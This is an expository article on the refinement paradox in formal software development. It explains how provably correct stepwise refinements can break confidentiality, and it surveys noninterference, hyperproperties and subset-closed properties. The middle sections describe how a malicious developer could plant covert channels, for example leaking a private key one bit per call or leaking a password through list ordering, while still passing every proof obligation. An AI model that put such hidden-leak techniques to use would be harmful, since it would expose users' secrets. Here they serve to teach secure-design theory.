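# The refinement paradox: how correct step-by-step implementation can break intended properties

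## Specifications, implementations and stepwise refinement

Stepwise refinement is a method of building software. A programmer starts from an abstract description of what a system must do (the specification) and replaces it, in small steps, with more concrete descriptions until one is detailed enough to run (the implementation). At each step the programmer checks the new description against the previous one. If every check succeeds, the running program meets the original specification, and nobody has to compare the two directly. Engineers have used the method for driverless trains and other systems where a fault could kill people. A well-known problem is that a chain of correct steps can lose a property the designers wanted, such as confidentiality. Explaining how this can happen requires a fairly exact definition of a correct step.

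In the 1960s, people who wanted to prove programs correct started with a finished program and then tried to construct the proof. Stepwise refinement began as an objection to this order. Dijkstra (1968), in *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness*, proposed deriving the program from its specification, and remarked in passing that a specification does not determine a unique program. Niklaus Wirth's 1971 paper *Program development by stepwise refinement* described programming as a sequence of design decisions about how to split tasks into subtasks and data into data structures.

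Such steps can be hard to judge by eye. *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements* (Back, 1980) showed how a programmer could prove them in an existing logic that extends first-order logic with infinitely long formulas. Back's method extended and formalised Dijkstra's technique of weakest preconditions. A program's weakest precondition for a desired result is the broadest condition on the starting state that guarantees the program will stop with that result. Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988) developed a closely related system in *On the Refinement Calculus*, as Joe Morris did independently. In these calculi, specifications and programs belong to a single language. A specification is a program too abstract for any computer to execute, and a programmer derives an executable program by rewriting the specification according to proven laws.

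Industry met these ideas mainly through Jean-Raymond Abrial's B method. *The Big Picture* (Lecomte, 2021) lists Dijkstra, Hoare, Jones, Morgan and He Jifeng as the method's scientific sources. Abrial's *B-Book* (1996) promised to assign programs to meanings, reversing the title of Robert Floyd's founding paper in the field, "Assigning Meanings to Programs". *Meanings as programs* (2025) calls this reversal provocative. The method's showcase application is the automatic control software for Line 14 of the Paris Metro, which took about 110,000 lines of B, 87,000 lines of Ada code and 29,000 lemmas. *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that the software was still in service more than 25 years later, but its publisher, CLEARSY, makes the main B tool and is not a neutral source.

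### What a specification leaves open

Take the integer square root. For a natural number n, it is the number r for which

r² ≤ n < (r + 1)².

*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) uses the integer square root to separate the "what" of a specification from the "how" of an implementation. The specification requires that r² ≤ n < (r + 1)². If n is 10, then r must be 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The formula determines r but not how to compute it. A programmer could count upwards from zero, repeatedly halve an interval, or look the answer up in a table.

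Many specifications also leave part of the "what" open. Suppose a routine must list the members of a set, each exactly once, in any order. For the set {2, 5, 9}, there are six acceptable lists. The routine meets its specification whether it lists the members in ascending order, follows their order in memory, or shuffles them on every call. This freedom is called nondeterminism. Morgan and colleagues give the example of a program that finds an integer square root of its input. For input 4, it may return 2 or −2, and it may return the same one every time or vary between runs. For input 3, it may do anything, because the specification has a precondition that the input is a perfect square, and the implementer may assume that the caller has met it.

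A specification is a set of permitted behaviours, and an implementation is a choice among them. For a routine that takes an input and stops, a behaviour is an input paired with an output. An operating system or a lift controller is supposed to keep running, so its behaviour has to be a trace, which records a whole execution as a sequence of states or events. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, represent systems this way, with infinite sequences of states, and count only the externally visible part of each state. The specification of a queue may mention the list of items waiting inside it, but the implementer has to reproduce only what goes in and what comes out. The implementation may also take five internal steps where the specification takes one, because Abadi and Lamport treat two sequences as equivalent when they differ only by repeated states.

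### Refinement as inclusion

With traces in hand the definition is short. A concrete system C refines an abstract system A when every trace of C is also a trace of A:

traces(C) ⊆ traces(A).

The routine that always lists members in ascending order refines the any-order specification because it keeps only one of the six permitted lists. A routine that omits a member once in a million calls does not refine it, because at least one of its traces is outside the permitted set.

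Taken literally, the definition lets a program refine a specification by doing less. For example, a queue that never accepts an item meets the requirement never to deliver a wrong one. Abadi and Lamport therefore include in a specification both safety properties, which forbid bad events, and liveness properties, which require certain good events to happen eventually. A more extreme case is a statement with no permitted outcomes. It refines every specification, because the empty set is a subset of every set, but no computer can execute it. Morgan and colleagues call it a miracle and keep it in the calculus because it simplifies derivations, much as negative numbers simplify arithmetic.

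Their calculus also shows how refinement handles inputs for which the specification guarantees nothing. Suppose an abstract program may halve x if x is divisible by 2, and may divide x by 3 if x is divisible by 3. It can turn 6 into 3 or 2, but it aborts on 7 because neither option applies. A second program halves x if x is even and otherwise divides it by 3, discarding any remainder. It always turns 6 into 3, and it turns 7 into 2. The second program refines the first. An aborting program counts as one that might do anything, so any result for 7 is allowed and the inclusion still holds.

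Refinement can also be defined by what it preserves. Back (1980), in *On the notion of correct refinement of programs*, calls P′ a correct refinement of P when P′ satisfies every specification that P satisfies. Whether a refinement is correct therefore depends on which specifications are considered. Partial correctness requires that a program never stop with a wrong answer, and total correctness also requires that it stop. An endless loop never gives a wrong answer, so replacing a sorting routine with one is a valid refinement under partial correctness but not under total correctness. Morgan (2009), in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, describes refinement in general as implication between the properties of specification and implementation, for all properties "of a certain kind decided beforehand". Refinement does not guarantee that properties of other kinds are preserved.

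### Long chains and large programs

Engineers want refinement to be transitive, meaning that if B refines A and C refines B, then C refines A. Trace inclusion is transitive because a subset of a subset is a subset. Transitivity lets a programmer check each new version against only the previous one and still know that it refines the original specification. Otherwise, the programmer would have to check every version against the original, which would get harder as the program moved further from it.

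Back illustrates such a development with a program to compute X to the power Y using only simple arithmetic. The first version keeps three variables, u, v and z, so that

uᵛ × z = Xʸ, where y stands for the given exponent Y.

A program to compute X^Y can begin with u = X, v = Y and z = 1, so that z · u^v = X^Y. It repeats the instruction "decrease v so that the equation stays true" until v reaches 0, at which point z is the answer. That instruction is still a specification. One way to refine it is to subtract 1 from v and multiply z by u. A faster way is to halve v and square u whenever v is even, and to subtract and multiply only when v is odd. Both refinements are valid. For an exponent of 1,000, the slow program repeats its loop 1,000 times and the fast one 15 times, yet the specification gives no reason to prefer either. This is because, as Jaeger and Hardin explain, refinement compares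 systems as black boxes, by their inputs and outputs, and normally leaves out running time and memory use.

Refinement should also be monotonic. If Q refines P, then replacing P with Q inside any larger program should refine that program. This lets a team divide the work. Morgan describes the practical benefit as a guarantee that a programmer who refines one small part has not destroyed colleagues' work.

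Dividing the work takes some preparation, though. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) shows this with a program that prints the first thousand prime numbers. The first version has two instructions, one to fill a table with the primes and one to print the table. Two programmers cannot yet take one each, because the table's structure is undecided. It could be a row of true-or-false entries showing whether each natural number is prime, or an array whose k-th entry is the k-th prime. Dijkstra chose the array, which suits the printing better, and after that programmers could develop the two instructions separately.

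### Changing how data is stored

Dijkstra's choice of an array is an example of data refinement, in which the concrete system represents its information differently from the abstract one. The change can be drastic. Jaeger and Hardin give an example in B of a system that stores natural numbers and, on request, returns the largest so far.

| | Specification | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | a set S | a single number s |
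| At the start | S is empty | s = 0 |
| store(n) | add n to S | if s < n, set s to n |
| get | if S is not empty, return its maximum | return s |

After a user stores 4, 9 and 2, the abstract system holds {2, 4, 9} and the concrete one holds only 9, but both return 9. The implementation can legitimately discard the rest of the specification's state because no operation lets a user retrieve it.

To prove that this works, the programmer writes down a relation between the two states, called a gluing invariant, which here is s = max(S ∪ {0}). The B tools then generate proof obligations, the mathematical statements someone must prove before the step counts as valid. Roughly, each obligation is to show that if the two states satisfy the invariant and the caller has respected the precondition, then whatever the concrete operation does, the abstract operation could have given the same output and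 left the two states satisfying the invariant again.

In this case the proofs are easy. At the start S is empty and max({0}) is 0, which is the initial value of s. When a user stores n, the new maximum is the larger of n and s, which the implementation keeps. When a user calls get, the precondition ensures that S has at least one member, and since natural numbers are never below 0, the extra 0 in the invariant cannot affect the maximum. If S is empty, the implementation returns 0, which is allowed because the specification does not constrain the result in that case. Each proof concerns one operation, and by induction they cover executions of any length.

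Hoare (1972), in *Proof of Correctness of Data Representations*, had given an early method of this type, using a function that maps each concrete value to the abstract value it stands for. The refinement mappings of Abadi and Lamport do the same for whole state machines. A plain function of this kind does not work for the maximum example, because s = 9 may stand for {9} or for {4, 9}, depending on what the user stored earlier. For such cases, Abadi and Lamport add a history variable, which records past events without affecting the system's visible behaviour. They proved that, under three fairly technical assumptions, history variables and variables that anticipate future choices are together always enough to ensure that a mapping exists.

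### Freedom and ignorance

So far, nondeterminism has meant freedom left to the implementer, but someone or something will eventually make the choice. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, was content to let either the machine or the programmer make it, and valued nondeterministic programs as intermediate steps towards the final program.

In security, nondeterminism often has a second meaning, an observer's uncertainty about what has happened. Two small programs from Morgan show how the two meanings can differ. Both set a hidden variable h to 0 or 1. The first chooses between two separate instructions, "set h to 0" and "set h to 1", while the second makes the choice inside one indivisible instruction. Suppose an observer has the source code and can step through it with a debugger that shows which instruction runs but never the value of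 h. After the first program, the observer knows h because they saw which instruction ran. After the second, they cannot tell which value h has. A list of permitted results cannot distinguish the programs, because h can end as 0 or 1 in both. Morgan therefore also records the set of values that the observer cannot rule out at the end of a given run.

Noninterference, which comes from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), is the standard way to state that an observer learns nothing about a secret. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. For any sequence of commands, running the system without the first group's commands must give every member of the second group exactly the same output as running the full sequence. If the first group creates a file, for instance, a member of the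 second group who asks whether the file exists must still get the answer "no". In the usual application, the first group handles secrets and the second is a low-level observer, so what the observer sees must not depend on secret inputs or actions. Checking this always requires comparing two executions, so a single trace of any length is not enough.

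## How a correct refinement can reveal a secret

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. The security policy requires that the possible outputs not depend on h. The system satisfies this policy because it may output 0 or 1 whatever the value of h. But a programmer may refine it into a system that always outputs h, which reveals the secret to anyone who sees the output.

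The programmer can make this refinement in two steps, first removing the option of outputting a fixed 1, which leaves 0 or h, and then removing the fixed 0, which leaves only h.

| Options left | Possible outputs if h = 0 | Possible outputs if h = 1 | Policy satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or h | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | yes |
| 0 or h | 0 | 0 or 1 | no |
| h | 0 | 1 | no |

A behaviour here is a value of h paired with an output. The original system permits four behaviours, the system with two options permits three, and the system that always outputs h permits two. Each set contains the next, so both steps are valid refinements. The policy already fails after the first step, because the system can now output 1 only if h is 1.

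The programmer could instead have kept the fixed 0 and thrown out the other two options. The output would then be 0 whatever the secret was, and the policy would hold. But both programs are correct refinements, and the definition of refinement includes no criterion for preferring the harmless one.

Listing h among the options makes the danger easy to spot but doesn't change what the specification permits. Outputting h always means outputting 0 or 1, so the specification "output 0 or 1" permits the same four behaviours, and "always output h" refines it too. A designer can therefore run into the problem without ever mentioning the secret. In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan (2007) considers a variable v that an attacker can see and a variable h that the attacker cannot, both with values from a set T. "Set v to h" is then a valid refinement of "choose v from T", and Morgan calls this step the Refinement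 Paradox.

### How much each step reveals

The policy only covers which outputs are possible. Measuring how much an output reveals requires probabilities, which the specification doesn't include. So suppose that h is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the system picks each of its remaining options equally often.

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon's entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible values and p is the probability of each. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a value the observer already knows has an entropy of 0. McIver and Morgan, in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, define the information that escapes during a run as the observer's uncertainty about the hidden variable beforehand minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Here the uncertainty beforehand is 1 bit.

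With the options 0, 1 and h, the output equals the secret two times out of three, because h always matches and so does exactly one of the two fixed values. An observer who sees a 1 should therefore believe with probability 2/3 that h is 1. The remaining uncertainty is

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918,

so about 0.08 bits have escaped.

With the options 0 and h, the output is 1 only if the secret is 1 and the system happens to pick h, which has a probability of 1/4. In that case the observer is certain. The output is 0 in the remaining 3/4 of cases, and h is then 1 with probability (1/4) ÷ (3/4) = 1/3, which again leaves an uncertainty of 0.918. The average is

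(3/4) × 0.918 + (1/4) × 0 ≈ 0.689,

and about 0.31 bits have escaped. When the only option is h, the output removes all uncertainty and the full bit escapes.

So the original system leaks a little even though it satisfies the policy. A leak of 0.08 bits matters if the observer can run the system repeatedly while h stays the same. Someone who collects 25 outputs, each from a fresh random choice, and guesses whichever value came up more often will be right about 96% of the time. A policy about possible outputs cannot rule this out, because 0 and 1 are both possible on every run.

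### A machine that gives away its key

Jaeger and Hardin show how a program can leak more than one bit. Their specification, written in B, describes a machine that stores nothing and has one operation, go, which returns either true or false. One obvious refinement always returns true and another always returns false.

They also give a devious refinement with a variable called dump, which starts equal to a private key. Each time a user calls go, the program returns true if dump is even and false if it is odd, then halves dump, rounding down. If the key is 13, the first four calls work as follows.

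| Call | dump before the call | Output | Binary digit revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | false | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | true | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | false | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | false | 1 |

An observer who knows the trick reads each false as 1 and each true as 0, starting with the lowest bit, and gets 1 + 0 + 4 + 8 = 13. After that, `dump` is 0 and every later call returns true. A 256-bit key would take 256 calls, and if the key was random, the outputs would look like coin flips to anyone who didn't know the trick.

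This refinement passes every check. The specification has no state, so the gluing invariant need only require that dump is a natural number, and halving a natural number and rounding down gives another natural number. The programmer must also prove that the abstract operation could have returned any result the refined one returns, which is true because the abstract operation may return either value. The private key appears nowhere in the specification, so no proof obligation concerns it.

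Jaeger and Hardin consider a malicious developer who delivers a booby-trapped program along with a machine-checked proof that it is correct. Their more realistic examples exploit freedoms that most designers would consider harmless. One is a login manager with an operation that lists the existing accounts in any order. In the specification, only the login operation depends on the passwords, so a reader could easily assume that the passwords are confidential. The malicious version of the listing operation compares the administrator's password with a value that the developer can change between calls. If the password is smaller, the program lists the accounts in ascending order, and otherwise in descending order. Once the system has two accounts, the order reveals whether the password is smaller than the chosen value. By halving the range of possible passwords with each call, the developer can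 find one password among a million in 20 calls.

The developer can also exploit inputs that the specification doesn't cover. Suppose a function must return the first element of a list, but its specification doesn't define the result for an empty list. The program can then return a secret whenever someone passes it an empty list. In another of Jaeger and Hardin's examples, an operation reads files, and its specification applies only to files that exist. When someone asks for a missing file, the malicious version creates it, puts confidential data in it, and gives access only to a user whom the developer has made up. The refinement is still valid, even though the operation was supposed to read files and now also writes them.

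The secret can also be a user's action rather than a stored value. In *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, Ryan uses CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation for systems that interact through events, to describe a machine shared by a high-level user and a low-level one. The high-level user performs one of two actions, h₁ or h₂. After either action, the machine chooses whether to offer the low-level user l₁ or l₂. A valid refinement can always offer l₁ after h₁ and l₂ after h₂, so the low-level user can work out what the high-level user did. McIver and Morgan point out that a mole, a high-level user who wants to pass information down, can also exploit open choices of this type by using the two actions as a code.

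Ryan explains that refinement makes systems more predictable. Engineers want this in a driverless train, but it can be disastrous for secrecy, because an observer who can predict more of a system's behaviour can infer more from the little they see. Ryan mentions stream ciphers, which encrypt a message by combining it with a long sequence of random-looking bits and would be worthless if that sequence were predictable.

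### Jacob's work and the name

Researchers had noticed the problem by the late 1980s. Morgan cites Jeremy Jacob's *Security Specifications* (1988) as a source for it, and Ryan credits both that paper and a 1994 paper by John McLean. According to Ryan, Jacob thought that nobody could call a system secure or insecure outright and that people could only show that one system is at least as secure as another.

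The comparison starts from what a low-level observer sees. For each observation t, let infer(t) be the set of all the system's executions that are consistent with it. System P is at least as secure as system Q if

infer_Q(t) ⊆ infer_P(t)

for every observation t that Q can produce. In other words, P always leaves the observer with at least as many possibilities. If the observer sees a 0 from the system with options 0, 1 and h, the secret could be either value. If they see a 0 from the system that always outputs h, the secret must be 0.

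A refinement can remove executions but never add any, so the sets of possibilities can only shrink or stay the same. Jacob's ordering therefore ranks any refinement that removes an execution below its specification. That includes the harmless system that always outputs 0, since none of its executions is consistent with an output of 1. The ordering reflects the danger but cannot distinguish safe refinements from unsafe ones. Ryan suggests a different reason why the idea failed to catch on, which is that people wanted to be able to call a system secure. Ryan found this objection weak, because it isn't meaningful to call a safe simply "secure" either, and buyers compare safes by how long they withstand an attack.

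A year later, Jacob's *On the Derivation of Secure Components* (1989) gave two theorems about deriving secure components from specifications. It also warned against applying conclusions about systems with two users to systems with many. A small example shows how that can go wrong. Suppose a system flips a fair coin to get a random bit r, shows r to one user, and tells another user only whether r equals the secret bit h. If h is equally likely to be 0 or 1, neither user alone learns anything about h, so checking each user separately finds no leak. If the two share what they were shown, they can work out h.

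The name came later, and apparently no one person invented it. Roscoe (1995), in *CSP and determinism in security modelling*, wrote of security properties with the "paradoxical property" that refinement does not preserve them. By 2001, Ryan was writing of "what is sometimes referred to as the refinement paradox", and Mantel (2001) called it well known that refinement does not in general preserve restrictions on the flow of information. The problem also discouraged people from combining refinement and security. McIver (2009) recalls that until recently researchers had considered the two "uneasy bedfellows".

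### Is it a paradox?

Several of the people who use the name "refinement paradox" also object to it. McIver and Morgan write in a footnote that it is "of course not a paradox", and compare secrecy with speed, which ordinary refinement doesn't preserve either. They are right that there is no contradiction, because every step is valid and the definition of refinement doesn't guarantee that the policy will still hold. The result is surprising because people expected correct refinement to preserve the policy, and researchers disagree about where the mistake lies.

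Roscoe rejected the claim that the specification was secure. In *Non-interference through determinism* (1996), Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf wrote, in a remark quoted by McIver and Morgan, that it would take a good deal of sophistry to call a process secure if it "is allowed to behave as though it were insecure". The system with options 0, 1 and h is allowed to output h every time, so on this view it was insecure from the start and refinement only exposed the insecurity.

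McIver and Morgan's measure of leakage supports this diagnosis. The figures of 0.08, 0.31 and 1 bit assume that the system picks its options at random. But an open choice in a specification has no probabilities attached, and an implementer may settle it in any way. McIver and Morgan therefore take the worst case over every way of settling it. If a program can set a visible variable to any value in a set L, and a hidden variable has values in a set H, they find that the worst-case leak is the smaller of log₂|H| and log₂|L|, where |H| and |L| are the sizes of the sets. If both variables are single bits, the worst-case leak is 1 bit.

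| Options left | Leak if the system picks at random (bits) | Leak in the worst case (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or h | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0 or h | 0.31 | 1 |
| h | 1 | 1 |

If a specification is judged by its worst permitted behavior, refinement can't make it less secure. This also explains the Boolean machine, because a specification that permits any sequence of trues and falses permits the sequence that spells out the key. But by Roscoe's standard, many ordinary specifications are insecure. "List the accounts in any order" becomes a security flaw, although leaving such details open is much of the point of writing a specification. Roscoe's remedy was to require that everything the low-level user sees be deterministic. Ryan points out that this is awkward for encryption, because the low-level user may see ciphertext that should be unpredictable.

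Jaeger and Hardin think "paradox" may be an overstatement and that the mistake is in what people expect of refinement. Refinement preserves the properties that a specification describes, but not properties of the specification itself. For example, the specification "output 0 or 1" has the property of permitting exactly two outputs, and nobody is surprised when a program that always outputs 0 lacks it. "The possible outputs do not depend on h" is the same type of property, because it concerns the whole range of permitted behaviours and nobody can judge it from a single one. A refined system can therefore violate the policy even though the original specification permitted its every behaviour.

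Their other argument is weaker. They suggest that confidentiality restricts how a program produces its result, whereas refinement concerns only the result itself. But a program can use a secret without revealing it. For example, a program that subtracts the key from itself and outputs the answer always outputs 0. The leak in the Boolean machine, meanwhile, is entirely in its outputs, and an observer could find it by comparing runs with different keys, without looking inside the machine. Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference is also a condition on outputs. Ordinary refinement lacks a comparison between executions, which has little to do with whether anyone looks inside the program.

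For Morgan, the fault is in the refinement order. Whoever designs an order has to decide which observations count, and the usual orders for sequential programs count the values of variables but not what an attacker can work out from them. McIver and Morgan illustrate the gap with two specifications:

- always set l to 0, or always set l to 1
- always set l to either 0 or 1.

The specification "always set l to 0, or always set l to 1" requires the implementer to choose one value and use it on every run, so l can't reveal anything about the secret h. "Always set l to either 0 or 1" allows a new choice on each run, and the program may look at h before choosing. The standard mathematical models of programs treat the two specifications as identical. McIver and Morgan think this is right for everyday programming, where the difference doesn't matter, but in security the difference determines whether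 an implementation can leak h.

A designer usually wants something in between, a program that may choose afresh each time but whose choice cannot depend on h. The standard models cannot express this, which is probably the main reason the result is surprising. The definition of refinement lets the choice depend on everything, including h, but it is natural to read "0, 1 or h" as a blind choice.

Morgan's diagnosis also covers a program that outputs nothing. Suppose a specification lets a system choose its secret key from two values. One valid refinement always chooses the same value, so anyone who has read the program knows the key without watching it run. A policy about outputs would not catch this. Morgan's remedy is a refinement order that also tracks the values an attacker cannot rule out and rejects any step that shrinks this set.

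The three views lead to different decisions about the Boolean machine. Roscoe would reject the specification because it leaves the output open. Jaeger and Hardin would accept the program as a refinement and rely on a separate analysis of which results depend on the key. Morgan would keep the specification and reject the program. Ryan also considers proving secrecy again after every step. This is safe but laborious, and it makes developers re-examine a property they have already established, which Mantel considers it essential for stepwise development to avoid.

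## Which properties survive the removal of choices

Only some properties need a new proof after every refinement. If a specification permits no behaviour in which a driverless train opens its doors while moving, then no refinement permits one either, so there is no need to check again. Secrecy does need a new proof each time, as do some unrelated requirements. A short mathematical condition determines which properties every refinement preserves.

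### Requirements on one execution and on all of them

Clarkson and Schneider model a system as a non-empty set of traces. A trace property is also a set of traces, namely all those that meet some requirement. One of their examples is the policy that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. To judge a trace, an auditor looks for a file read followed by a network write, and no other trace matters. A system T satisfies a trace property P if all its traces are in P:

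T ⊆ P.

A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of traces. Formally, it is the set of all systems that meet the requirement, so T satisfies a hyperproperty H if

T ∈ H.

*Whither Specifications as Programs* (Naumann and Ngo, 2019) compares programs with books. A book is spelled correctly if each of its sentences is, so a proofreader can check the sentences one at a time. A reader can't judge whether the book is suspenseful by looking at each sentence separately.

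Every trace property P has a matching hyperproperty, the set of all systems whose traces are all in P. Some hyperproperties match no trace property, and this difference matters for refinement.

If a concrete system C refines an abstract system A, then C ⊆ A. If A also satisfies a trace property P, then

C ⊆ A ⊆ P,

so C satisfies P too. That is the whole proof that removing traces never breaks a trace property.

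The argument does not work for hyperproperties, because C ⊆ A and A ∈ H do not imply C ∈ H. They do so for every choice of A and C exactly when H is subset-closed, which means that

if A ∈ H and C is a non-empty subset of A, then C ∈ H.

If H is subset-closed, every refinement of a system in H is also in H. If H is not subset-closed, some system A in H has a non-empty subset C outside H, and C is a valid refinement of A that lacks the property. Clarkson and Schneider state this result, which follows almost directly from the definitions. It is useful because a designer can find out whether a requirement is subset-closed before anyone writes a program. A requirement that is not subset-closed may survive a particular refinement, but someone has to check each one.

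### Why a better list does not help

In ordinary refinement, a specification amounts to a list of permitted behaviours. No such list can state a property that is not subset-closed, however detailed the designers make it. Suppose that a list P captured a hyperproperty H exactly, so that a system is in H if and only if all its traces are in P. Removing traces from a system in H would leave only traces that are in P, so the smaller system would also be in H. H would therefore be subset-closed.

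*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) makes this argument about confidentiality. One confidentiality requirement is that anything the low-level user might see is compatible with anything the high-level user might have done. A system that permits every trace satisfies this trivially, so a list of allowed traces that captured the requirement would have to include every trace. But then a system that copies the high-level user's input to the low-level user would also satisfy the list, even though it violates the requirement.

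McLean notes that an implementation can lose the property even though its specification had it, but considers it more fundamental that the property cannot itself be a specification of this kind. If refinement can break a property, that property cannot be stated as a list. The converse is false, because some hyperproperties survive every refinement but still cannot be stated as a list, as the example below shows.

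A designer can write a list of permitted behaviours that is stricter than the requirement. For example, no refinement of "always output 0" reveals a secret, but this specification also rules out the equally harmless program that always outputs 1. A designer can instead specify a condition on whole programs, as in Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project*.

### Nine refinements of a one-bit system

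Suppose that a secret is 0 or 1, that a low-level observer sees an output of 0 or 1, and that the specification permits all four combinations. A refinement that still accepts both secrets must permit at least one output for each. It can permit only 0, only 1, or both, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 such systems, including the specification itself. (Six other subsets of the four combinations accept only one secret, and would be no use to anyone who had the other.)

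Goguen and Meseguer originally defined noninterference for deterministic systems. A deterministic system has no choices to remove, so as long as it still accepts every command, refinement cannot change what it does. The problem arose when researchers extended the definition to nondeterministic systems.

Generalized noninterference, which McCullough introduced, is one such extension. In the version Clarkson and Schneider take from McLean, a system satisfies this property if, for any two of its traces t₁ and t₂, the system also has a trace t₃ with the same high-level inputs as t₁ and the same low-level events as t₂. In the one-bit example, this means that every secret can occur with every output the system ever produces.

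Observational determinism is stricter. It requires that any two executions that look the same to the low-level observer at the start keep looking the same. Here the observer initially sees nothing of the secret, so all executions look the same at the start and must produce the same output.

| Outputs if the secret is 0 | Outputs if the secret is 1 | Generalized noninterference | Observational determinism |
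|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | no | no |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | no | no |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | no | no |
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | yes | no |

Generalized noninterference holds in three of the nine systems: the one that always outputs 0, the one that always outputs 1, and the original specification. Of the six systems that fail, two reveal the secret on every run, one by copying it and the other by outputting its opposite. The other four reveal it only on some runs, as the system with options 0 and h did.

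Removing any single combination from the specification breaks generalized noninterference, but removing a second one can restore it. Suppose a programmer first removes the combination of secret 0 and output 1. Then removing secret 1 with output 1 leaves a program that always outputs 0 and is secure, whereas removing secret 1 with output 0 leaves a program that outputs the secret. Proving secrecy again after every step, which Ryan considered, would therefore reject some chains of refinements that end in a secure program.

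Observational determinism, by contrast, is subset-closed, because removing executions cannot make two remaining executions look different. But no list of permitted behaviours can express it. Such a list would have to accept both the system that always outputs 0 and the one that always outputs 1. Together, these two systems produce all four combinations of secret and output, so the list would also accept the original specification and the program that copies the secret, both of which violate observational determinism.

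The drawback is that the original specification does not satisfy observational determinism, so a designer who wants this property's protection has to give up the freedom to vary the output.

One of two ways to try to repair generalized noninterference is to accept just enough additional systems to make it subset-closed. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) illustrates this with a requirement on three traces that accepts only the systems {t₁} and {t₂, t₃}. Accepting {t₂} and {t₃} as well makes the requirement subset-closed. This repair is useless for generalized noninterference. The full specification satisfies the policy, so the repaired policy would have to accept all nine systems, including the one that copies the secret.

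The other way is to accept only systems whose every refinement satisfies the policy. This rules out the specification, because one of its refinements copies the secret. Only "always 0" and "always 1" remain, and they are exactly the systems that satisfy observational determinism. In this example, Roscoe's requirement of determinism is therefore the weakest restriction that protects the secret under every refinement.

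### A test based on quantifiers

Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, give a test that usually makes listing refinements unnecessary. It applies to a requirement written as a series of quantifiers over executions ("for all executions" or "there exists an execution"), followed by a condition on the executions chosen. If every quantifier is "for all", the requirement survives refinement, because removing executions only reduces the number of cases in which the condition has to hold. If any quantifier is "there exists", the requirement may not survive, because a programmer may remove the execution that made it true.

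Observational determinism begins "for all t₁, for all t₂", so it passes. Generalized noninterference begins

∀t₁ ∀t₂ ∃t₃,

and the example shows what goes wrong. In the original specification, the choice of t₁ with secret 0 and t₂ with output 1 requires a t₃ that has both. Remove that one execution and the policy fails, even though t₁ and t₂ are still there.

| Requirement | Quantifiers | Guaranteed to survive refinement? |
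|---|---|---|
| No network write after a file read | ∀ | yes |
| Observational determinism | ∀∀ | yes |
| A larger input always gives a larger output | ∀∀ | yes |
| Generalized noninterference | ∀∀∃ | no |
| At least two different outcomes are possible | ∃∃ | no |

The condition after the quantifiers may refer only to the chosen executions. If it could refer to the whole system, someone could hide a "there exists" inside it, and the test would be worthless.

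Some logics make the quantifiers explicit. One of the best known is HyperLTL, which adds quantifiers over executions to an existing logic for describing how a system behaves over time. The HyperLTL formula for generalized noninterference in *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (2025) has the same ∀∀∃ pattern. HyperLTL cannot express every hyperproperty (Finkbeiner, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, 2025), so the test will not settle every case.

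Some requirements about knowledge survive refinement. Naumann and Ngo mention a distributed system in which each process should know which process is the leader. A process knows something if it is true in every execution consistent with what the process has observed. The leader must therefore be the same in any two executions that look the same to a process. Refinement removes possible executions, so each process knows at least as much as before. Confidentiality requires that an observer not know something, so removing executions can violate it.

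Passing the test is sufficient for a property to survive refinement, but not necessary. *Hyper Separation Logic (extended version)* (2026) contains an example in which a program writes some natural number no greater than 9 into memory. The property is that there exists an execution whose value is at least as large as the value in every other execution. The formula begins with "there exists", so it does not pass the test, but the property survives because any non-empty set of natural numbers up to 9 has a largest member. If the program could write any real number from 0 to 9, a refinement could remove only 9, leaving no largest value. Survival can therefore depend on the possible values as well as on the quantifiers.

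### Violations that more executions cannot repair

Clarkson and Schneider proved that another large class of requirements, the safety hyperproperties, survives the removal of choices. Their proof does not depend on how the requirements are written. A safety property forbids some bad event. If an execution violates it, a finite part of that execution is enough to show this, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A safety hyperproperty is similar, except that the evidence may consist of finite parts of several executions. Once a system has produced that evidence, neither continuing those executions nor adding others can make the system acceptable.

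All safety hyperproperties are subset-closed. Suppose that A satisfies one and that a refinement C violates it. Then C contains a finite set of partial executions that proves the violation. Every execution of C is also an execution of A, so A contains the same set and violates the hyperproperty too, which contradicts the assumption.

Two executions that look the same at first and different later are enough to show a violation of observational determinism, but some other requirements need more than two. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which an attacker needs to reconstruct it. The system must never output all k shares, even across different executions. With five shares, it may take five executions to show a violation, each revealing one share and harmless by itself. Refinement can reduce the number of shares the system reveals but never increase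 it.

Clarkson and Schneider also show how to turn such a requirement into an ordinary safety property. If evidence of a violation never involves more than k executions, k copies of the system can be modeled as running side by side, with each combined run treated as a single execution. Observational determinism needs only two copies, and the property becomes "if the copies look the same at the start, they continue to look the same". This also explains why refinement is harmless here. Removing executions from the original system only removes runs from the combined system, and a safety property still holds when runs are removed.

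Some subset-closed requirements are not safety hyperproperties. For example, "every request eventually gets a response" is a trace property, so it survives refinement. But no finite observation can refute it, because the response might still arrive.

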